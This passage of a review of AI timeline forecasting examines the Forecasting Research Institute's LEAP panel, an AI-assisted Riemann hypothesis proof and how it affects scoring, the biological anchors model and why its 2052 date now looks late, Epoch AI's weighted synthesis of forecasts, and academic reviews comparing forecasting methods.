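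The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. That is a forecast of a vote, which can differ a good deal from the probability of the event. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

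0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%.

Readers can't tell from her answer of 30% that her probability was 25%, because another expert who was certain that progress would be ambiguous and would split the panel 30 to 70 would give the same answer.

Outside readers noticed the problem, and the institute had corrected the paper by early December 2025. The paper now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Some respondents probably made the same mistake when reading the question, so it is still unclear what the 23% measures.

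The institute asked about a vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, and a vote gives a definite result to score the forecasts against. It could also have asked experts for their own probabilities in a separate question, and scored only their answers about the vote.

The names of the scenarios caused another problem. The white paper's summary described slow progress as a plateau close to current levels, but the slow scenario shown to respondents included robots that could load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents had no option for less progress than that, so anyone expecting stagnation had to choose "slow".

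#### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP also asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by mid-2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

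On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and the organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day.

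The forecasting question is still open even though the mathematical question is settled. It will resolve as "No" unless the Clay institute credibly reports that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, found a solution. The organisers will ask five specialists whether AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI", and a majority must agree for the help to count as substantial.

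On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance. It also defended the "unhurried nature" of the institute's evaluation and said that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof would be arduous. The institute had already responded in September to claims that someone had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the six.

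The delay could change the scores substantially. If the Clay institute reports a solution in time and the specialists agree, the 10% forecast for 2027 will have a Brier score of 0.81. If the report comes in 2028, the same forecast will score 0.01, even though the proof appeared more than a year before the deadline. The delay is less likely to affect the forecasts for 2030 and 2040, which would score 0.64 and 0.16 if those questions resolve as "Yes".

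A single early success doesn't make 20% by 2030 a bad forecast, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But it counts in favour of the experts who gave higher probabilities, including the quarter of experts who put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.

#### Changing views in 2026

The panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a first-wave question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists compared AI with earlier technologies on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

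These changes can't show whether anyone became more accurate. The institute doesn't plan to resolve the question, because the answer is too subjective.

In the same wave, experts and superforecasters forecast when more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. Assuming that it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a 50% chance by 2047.

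The 2050 date is easy to mistake for an ordinary even-odds forecast. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees before 2100. The chance of agreement by 2050 is closer to

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%,

and the overall probability doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions. The definition also leaves out physical work, so the date isn't comparable with the AI Impacts survey's even-odds date of 2047 for HLMI.

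Panelists in this wave predicted the longest METR time horizon that an AI would reach by the end of 2026, at a success rate of 80% rather than 50%. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, AI had made most of the progress that the panel expected by the end of it.

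### What a run of underestimates shows

The tournament and the panel both underestimated AI repeatedly, but these misses provide less independent evidence than they seem to. MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics, and language models drove the gains on all four of the tournament's AI tests. A forecaster who didn't foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all of them.

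A rough calculation shows how much this matters. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the probability assigned to a result at least as high as the actual one is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If four such questions are independent, the chance that the four probabilities add up to s or less is

s⁴ / 24, when s is no more than 1.

The superforecasters' four probabilities add up to 0.389, and a record as poor as theirs would happen by bad luck about once in 1,000 times. The experts' add up to 0.985, and a record like theirs would happen by bad luck about 4% of the time. If the four questions always resolved the same way, they would amount to a single test, and the chances would be closer to 10% and 25%. The true chances are somewhere in between, so the superforecasters' record looks poor under most assumptions, while the experts' could plausibly be bad luck.

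The LEAP results are more informative than another benchmark from 2022 would be, because the panelists made their forecasts three years later, when anyone could see how fast language models had improved. The median expert's forecast for the programming test was still far too low, which suggests that many forecasters adjusted too little after the first surprise. However, the programming test, the time horizon and the Riemann hypothesis all involve code or mathematics, on which AI companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI describes a similar concentration in a survey by AI Digest, in which about half of the questions on AI progress in 2025 were about benchmarks related to AI research.

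Timing also makes the interim record look worse than the final one may be. If a forecast for 2030 underestimates progress, the error is clear as soon as AI passes the predicted level, which could be in 2025, but an overestimate can't be confirmed until 2030. Early results from a long-running panel will therefore contain too many underestimates, even if its errors eventually balance out.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress by a wide margin. Most respondents to Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey expected the trend in training compute to last ten years, but it slowed well before that. The organisers' questions about self-driving cars also show that a technology can improve for years without reaching full autonomy. These examples involve money, hardware and the physical world, which may limit progress in ways that don't apply to tests of mathematics and programming.

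The evidence so far supports earlier dates in judgmental forecasts of when AI will pass well-defined tests in mathematics and programming. It is much less useful for forecasting when AI will transform an economy, and it doesn't show how many years to subtract from an AGI forecast for a given error in forecasting a benchmark.

It also does not support every forecast that was faster than the panel's. Murphy and colleagues contrast their experts with the heads of AI companies, several of whom expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Many of those predictions were too vague to score. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, but two people with different definitions of AGI could disagree in 2029 about whether he was right.

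### Scoring the compute-based models

The compute-based models have no comparable record of scored forecasts, and most of the arrival dates they give are still in the future. Judgmental forecasters' underestimates can't substitute for such a record. For example, the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad result doesn't test a model that gives a date for transformative AI but makes no forecast about the Olympiad.

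Researchers could score parts of compute-based models now. These models include forecasts of the price of computing, how much companies will spend on training and how quickly algorithms will become more efficient. Each of these can be measured every year, so a modeller could give percentiles in advance and be scored in the same way as a LEAP panelist, with trend extrapolation as the baseline.

The model's estimate of how much compute would be enough for transformative AI is much harder to test. Suppose the estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's measurement, the mistake delays the arrival date by

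log(1,000) / log(4.5) ≈ 4.6 years.

If growth slows to one doubling every two years, the same mistake delays the arrival of transformative AI by about 20 years. A model could therefore forecast prices, spending and efficiency well for a decade and still give a badly wrong date. Yearly scores would test those forecasts, but its estimate of the compute required would be tested only when transformative AI arrived, or when companies had used that much compute without producing it.

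## Weighing many forecasts together: academic reviews and compute-based syntheses

Nobody can yet check a forecast of transformative AI against the outcome, so a reader who finds several forecasts with different dates has to decide how much to trust each one. Academic reviewers have mostly rated the methods behind such forecasts, while foundation-funded researchers have more often weighted the forecasts and combined their dates.

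### Academic reviews of method

The most relevant academic reviews are about estimating the probability of human extinction and other global catastrophes. These estimates have the same problem as AGI forecasts, since nobody can count how often an unprecedented event has happened.

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, compared seven ways to estimate the probability of extinction, from asking people to simulating large numbers of possible worlds. One method lets people leave part of their probability uncommitted. For example, someone might think that the evidence on human adaptability supports a 30% chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years and a 10% chance that it doesn't, and leave the other 60% uncommitted. The large surveys of AI timelines don't offer this option. Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods instead of choosing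 one.

*Futures* published a broader review in 2020, which its authors later reprinted as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods on four criteria:

- rigour, or how well the method uses the little evidence there is
- uncertainty, or how well it measures and handles what nobody knows
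- accessibility, or whether a small research group could apply it
- utility, or whether the results help people who make policy

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
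| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar procedures | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Every method scores low or very low on at least one criterion, and the more rigorous ones tend to be hard for a small team to use. The ratings are informal judgements, so they don't show which method predicts best.

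Beard and colleagues found that all the sources on AI relied at least partly on opinion, and that simple averaging was the usual way to combine opinions. They praised Grace's 2016 survey as an exception to a generally careless set, but still singled out AI as one of two areas where they wanted more structured methods. They suggested Delphi studies or the newer IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which participants argue openly about their estimates and then submit final ones anonymously.

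They also warned that multiplying the median answers to separate survey questions can give a misleading forecast. Suppose three experts give superintelligence a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving this century and, respectively, a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two medians, both 50%, gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

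The statistician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to forecasters who do better on test questions with known answers, and several studies have found it more accurate than plain averaging. Beard and colleagues doubted that it would work for unprecedented events, because nobody knows how skill at predicting near-term AI milestones relates to skill at predicting distant ones. Later results from the Forecasting Research Institute haven't settled the question.

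The two reviews disagree about what to do with the results. Tonn and Stiefel wanted a panel of experts to study the output of every method and then make an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues thought this would blend different perspectives into one, lose some of their insights and introduce new bias. They preferred researchers to choose whichever method suited their resources and purpose. Seth Baum, who co-wrote the 2011 expert assessment of AGI, wrote a reply to Beard and colleagues. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, GCRI's introduction to the reply, he calls their survey excellent and sets out to clarify further why such probabilities are so hard to estimate.

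There are still few journal reviews of AI forecasting as a whole. Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* surveys and classifies the tools people use to think about AI's future. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 13 Delphi studies on AI conducted between 2014 and 2024. They note that most of the forecasting literature they cover appears in blogs, forums and independently published reports rather than indexed journals. Their review is the broadest recent one, but it isn't systematic.

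### How biological anchors works

The best-known compute-based model began in 2020, when Open Philanthropy asked Cotra to report on when human-level AI would arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), describes the resulting 169-page report as officially informal. The report gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra first estimated how many calculations it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Nobody knew the number, so she made several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. One is the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. Another is all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolution, most of it in nematode worms. Others start from the number of adjustable values a model would need if it were about as large as the human brain or the human genome.

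For the brain-sized models, Cotra also varied the "horizon", roughly how long a model has to work on something before it can learn whether it did well. The same number of lessons takes far more compute if each lasts years rather than seconds. In Epoch AI's summary, the requirements range from about 10²⁴ calculations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor.

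She then gave the anchors weights that add up to 90%. Epoch AI explains that the other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The next step is to project how much training a developer could afford. In simplified form,

effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how far improved methods reduce the calculations needed for a given result. If methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much useful training.

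Finally, the model compares the two sides for each year:

P(transformative AI by year t) = w₁P(R₁ ≤ C(t)) + w₂P(R₂ ≤ C(t)) + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the uncertain requirements for the anchors, w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, and C(t) is the largest amount of effective compute that a developer could afford in year t.

An example with a single requirement shows what drives the date. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train. Suppose a transformative model needs 10³⁵, which is 12 factors of ten more. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

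12 / log₁₀(g) years.

This is about 22 years with g = 3.6, which gives a date in the early 2040s, and about 12 years with g = 10.7, which gives a date in the early 2030s. Cotra's estimate of the requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of roughly 300,000 to change the date by the same ten years.

### Why 2052 now looks late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The writer John Crox, using Epoch AI's figures, put the actual rate at 10.7. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, that assumption accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. She also left out the growing length of training runs.

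Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study of image-classification programs, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't optimise directly for a goal that has no test. Growth of 30% a year implies a halving time of about 32 months, twice as long as in the 2020 study. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program had become an easy task.

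Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's model, the date became 2030. Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was sound and that one bad estimate ruined the result. That is probably too generous, because the 2030 date comes from Davidson's model, not hers. The 2030 date also shows only that the corrected model agrees with current opinion, which could be wrong too.

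Alexander notes that the most extreme anchors hardly affected the median. The high and low ones cancel out, and the middle anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date by itself. The median is therefore less sensitive to odd anchors such as the nematodes, but the cancellation depends on the weights Cotra chose and isn't evidence that the middle anchor is right.

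Critics had anticipated some of these problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the method in 2021. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected that if the current approach to AI was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a new one long before then. No wholly new approach has appeared, but his view that 2052 was too late has held up well. nostalgebraist's main complaint was that the model depended on Moore's law continuing. He also noted in passing that Cotra had based her algorithmic forecast on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety group Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

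### Epoch AI's 2023 review

In January 2023, Epoch AI gathered ten influential forecasts and asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each. It treated five as models and five as judgments, and combined the two groups separately. Biological anchors received half of the total weight given to the models.

| Model | Basis for the date | Median | Chance by 2050 | Weight | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
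| Biological anchors | Compute needed and affordable | 2052 | 47% | 0.50 | 23.5% |
| Semi-informative priors | Years of AI research without success | After 2100 | 11% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Phase transitions | Gaps between past leaps in economic growth | After 2100 | 8% | 0.16 | 1.3% |
| Insight-based model | Share of the necessary discoveries already made | After 3000 | 8% | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| Whole brain emulation | When people could scan and simulate a brain | 2064 | 25% | 0.03 | 0.8% |
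| **Total** | | | | 1.00 | 28.9% |

Epoch AI calls biological anchors and whole brain emulation "inside-view" models, because they use details of how the technology might develop. The other three are "outside-view" models, which rely on broad historical patterns.

Davidson's semi-informative priors show how an outside view works. He treated AI research as a series of attempts, all of them failures so far, and adapted a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If there have been n failures and the first attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of success within the next k attempts is

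k / (n + k + 1/p − 1).

If each year from 1957 to 2020 counts as one attempt, there have been 64 failures. Laplace's original rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, which gives a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of success from 2021 to 2036. Few people would say that AI had an even chance of arriving in its first year, and with a first-year chance of 1%, the answer falls to 16/179, or about 9%. The result therefore depends on the assumed first-year chance, which nobody can measure, and on what counts as an attempt.

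#### The arithmetic for 2050

For the models, Epoch AI took a weighted average of the probabilities. It reasoned that each model starts from different assumptions, so a model's weight can represent the probability that its assumptions are right. The last column of the table sums to about 29%, but the published figure for 2050 is 27%.

The likely cause is that Epoch AI fitted gamma curves to the forecasts before combining them, which introduced small errors like those in the AI Impacts surveys. The printed figures also differ from the published combination in other years, giving 6% rather than 8% for 2030 and 51% rather than 54% for 2100. These small differences affect the median because the combined curve is so flat by the end of the century. Epoch AI's combined median is 2089, whereas the unfitted figures suggest a date in the 2090s.

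The choice of weights matters much more. Individual staff members gave biological anchors weights from 0.14 to 0.83. The most sceptical person's weights would have given a 16% chance by 2050, and the most trusting person's about 41%.

The reasoning behind the average also has gaps. The weights add up to 1, leaving no weight for the possibility that all five models are wrong. Whole brain emulation is also a separate route to advanced AI, so its assumptions and those of biological anchors could both be right.

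The judgment-based group consisted of two teams of forecasters, two individuals and one survey.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 60% | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 1.70 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky's personal forecast | 44% | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey of 2022 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

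Here Epoch AI used a weighted geometric average of the odds, where odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability. For 2050,

combined odds = 1.50^0.40 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.50^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 × 0.67^0.08 ≈ 1.34,

and 1.34/2.34 is 57%, as published. An ordinary weighted average also gives 57%, because these five forecasts are close together. The models are further apart, and combining them by odds would have given 24% instead of 29%.

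#### Forty-four years between the medians

The combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. Most of the 44-year gap comes from the outside-view models, which put much of their probability on later centuries. Epoch AI thought most of the human forecasters were reasoning from recent AI progress and paying less attention to long-run history.

The model-based and judgment-based forecasts weren't independent. Cotra's personal forecast came from the biological anchors model with new inputs, so her work had a weight of 0.5 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Karnofsky also drew on several of the models. The judgment-based figure is therefore weak confirmation of biological anchors.

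Karnofsky's entry shows another problem with fitted curves. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the last two points and ignored the first, which produced a 10% chance by 2024 and 24% by 2030. Epoch AI warned that the curve missed important parts of his view.

The review included no Delphi studies, which is understandable because hardly any Delphi panel had tried to predict when general AI would arrive. Its low weight for the survey of 738 AI researchers, the lowest of the five judgment-based forecasts, is more debatable. Epoch AI explains the high weights of Samotsvety and Metaculus partly by its staff's familiarity with them. Both had good records on short-term questions but none on forecasts decades ahead.

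Epoch AI said the review described other people's forecasts and didn't necessarily endorse them. It also warned that the forecasts had different targets. Samotsvety, for example, had forecast when an AI could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person.

### Later syntheses and current dates

By 2025, reviewers were less keen to calculate a single answer. Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism, compares forecasts from company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and Samotsvety. Todd lists each group's strengths and weaknesses and gives some weight to all of them, but he doesn't calculate a combined date. He concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, and that expert opinion can neither confirm it nor rule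 it out.

Todd's summary table gives the date by which each group saw a 25% chance of AGI. These dates ranged from 2026 for company leaders to 2047 for the superforecasters. This is a useful change from quoting medians, because people preparing for a risk need to know how early it could come. Beard and colleagues cite a stronger version of this argument from Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, who thinks safety planners should concentrate on the earliest possible date.

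The table's 2027 date for Metaculus was correct in January 2025 but is now out of date. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters had pushed their estimates back two years by February 2026, giving AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. As recently as 2020, they had expected AGI to be about 50 years away.

Epoch AI has switched to models that don't use biology. Its Direct Approach uses scaling laws to estimate an upper limit on the compute needed for transformative AI, then projects investment, hardware and algorithms much as Cotra did. Sarma and colleagues give its median forecast as about 2033, as of March 2026. A later Epoch AI model, GATE, adds the economic effects of automation, so forecasters can study how AI would affect output as well as when it might arrive.

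Sarma and colleagues advise decision makers not to average the available forecasts. They divide experts into three groups according to their views on how AI progress works. Some experts expect current methods and more computing power to produce AGI by the early 2030s. Others think AGI will require new ideas, which could put it in the late 2030s or well after 2050. A third group may accept early dates for the technology but expects the economy to change slowly. Averaging these views could produce a date that none of the groups expects.

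They also rate the evidence, as an academic reviewer would. They rate growth in compute, growth in investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as robust signals, and give specific dates their lowest rating. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict AGI.

The general shift is weaker evidence than its rating suggests. Sarma and colleagues say the shift is more convincing because it appears in several independent methods. But survey respondents, market traders and modellers all watched the same language models improve, and many read one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also warn elsewhere in the review that shared networks and incentives can produce shared errors.

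### The two approaches side by side

Some work belongs to both approaches, including the AI Impacts surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so the table shows typical practice.

| | Academic work | Compute-based syntheses |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | HLMI, a share of paid tasks, or a level of social change | Transformative AI or AGI, sometimes with several definitions mixed |
| **Main evidence** | Expert opinion, performance indicators and scenarios | Training compute, its price, algorithmic efficiency and a few trusted forecasters |
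| **Combination rule** | Averages or medians within one survey or panel, and seldom a formula across methods | Weighted averages of probabilities or odds, with weights chosen by staff, or an informal overall view |
| **Form of result** | Ranges of answers, maps of possible routes, and ratings of methods | Probabilities by year and a median date |
| **Checks** | Peer review, reanalysis of public survey data, and experiments on the methods, mostly with short-term questions | Published workings, critical essays and reruns with new data, but no systematic replication |

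Peer review checks whether researchers carried out and described a survey properly, but it can't show that a forecast date such as 2047 is right. Essays by outside critics found the main weakness in biological anchors within a few years, but they were no substitute for replication because nobody had the job of checking each input. Nostalgebraist's remark about algorithms, for example, was a side point in another argument.

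#### How the dates compare

The next table puts the main results together. The dates for AI researchers and conference attendees come from the surveys described earlier.

| Forecast | Made in | Target | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference attendees | 2018 | Many AI systems together doing 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Biological anchors | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 |
| Cotra's personal update | 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower threshold | 2040 |
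| Epoch AI's combined models | January 2023 | Mixed | 2089 |
| Epoch AI's combined judgments | January 2023 | Mixed | 2045 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI by a four-part test that includes robotics | 2033 |
| Direct Approach | March 2026 | Transformative AI | About 2033 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | Late 2050s |

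Before 2023, forecasts from the two bodies of work differed less than their methods would suggest. Biological anchors gave a date nine years earlier than the one from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, for a target that was arguably easier to reach. Cotra and Karnofsky had worked at the same foundation and used much of the same evidence, but their personal medians, 2040 and 2060, were 20 years apart.

The gap is wider among the forecasts from 2026, where the LEAP experts' date is more than 20 years later than those from Metaculus and the Direct Approach. Different definitions of AGI explain part of this gap. The LEAP question sets a demanding standard and also depends on a vote of the panel. As 80,000 Hours points out, a system could pass the Metaculus test without being able to do most remote jobs or help automate research. However, the Metaculus test also has a robotics requirement, which could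 delay a "yes".

Even with identical definitions, some disagreement would probably remain. The Direct Approach assumes that enough effective compute will produce transformative AI. A LEAP expert can doubt this, or expect companies to run into problems that scaling laws don't include. All the forecasts in the table also predate the mathematical results of late 2026, which may have changed some forecasters' minds.

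### The case for explicit models

With a model such as Cotra's, people can see exactly which assumptions they disagree about. Once Crox had better data on algorithms, he could replace one growth rate with another and see how far the date moved. This isn't possible with a survey median. When AI researchers' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, nobody could tell from the survey which of their assumptions had changed, or whether the researchers had thought in terms of assumptions at all.

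Other people can also use Cotra's model with their own inputs. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, related the 2022 tournament's forecasts to the model, so readers could compare the participants' beliefs about AI's arrival with their beliefs about its causes. Karnofsky has defended biological anchors more modestly, as a way to set rough limits on the date, and doesn't expect the method to identify the year.

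Publishing an assumption doesn't ensure that anyone will check it. Cotra told readers which estimate she had researched least, but her date of 2052 still became the field's standard. Her model gave transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, which is close to the median date Crox got by updating Davidson's version. Using a range for algorithmic progress, as Hobbhahn suggested, would have made an early date less surprising.

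An explicit calculation doesn't make experts agree either. Beard and colleagues describe two teams' estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza would cause a pandemic. Both teams multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Readers could see from the calculations where the teams disagreed, but not which team was right.

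### The case for using several methods

Academic forecasters who favour using several methods can reasonably respond to the failure of the 2052 date by arguing that planners should never have depended so heavily on one growth rate. Someone who also tracked test scores, interviewed specialists and wrote scenarios would have had several chances to notice that AI was improving faster than the model implied. The methods also answer different questions. A compute model can estimate the price of a training run but not how rival states might react to AGI, which a role-play exercise can explore.

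The ratings by Beard and colleagues partly support this argument. They rate surveys as fairly easy to run but bad at handling uncertainty, and Bayesian networks as good at handling uncertainty but requiring a lot of expertise. A team that used both could cover some of the weaknesses of each. Beard and colleagues would still object to merging the results into one number, since the reader could then no longer see where the methods disagreed.

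Defenders of explicit models can reply that combining methods reduces error only if the methods err in different ways. Superforecasters, subject experts and survey respondents all expected slower progress than occurred on many tests, so adding their opinions to Cotra's model would not necessarily have corrected it. Combining models may not help either. Epoch AI's review combined five, and its result, 2089, is further from most current estimates than the estimate from biological anchors alone.

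Current estimates may be too early, so that comparison isn't decisive. The outside-view models that produced the late date were included to allow for obstacles that nobody had foreseen, and a few years of fast progress can't rule those out. But a forecaster who includes such models should say how much weight they get and what evidence would reduce it. Epoch AI published its weights, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the date. A planner who forms an overall impression from a survey, a scenario and a trend line is also weighting them, but nobody else can check the weights.
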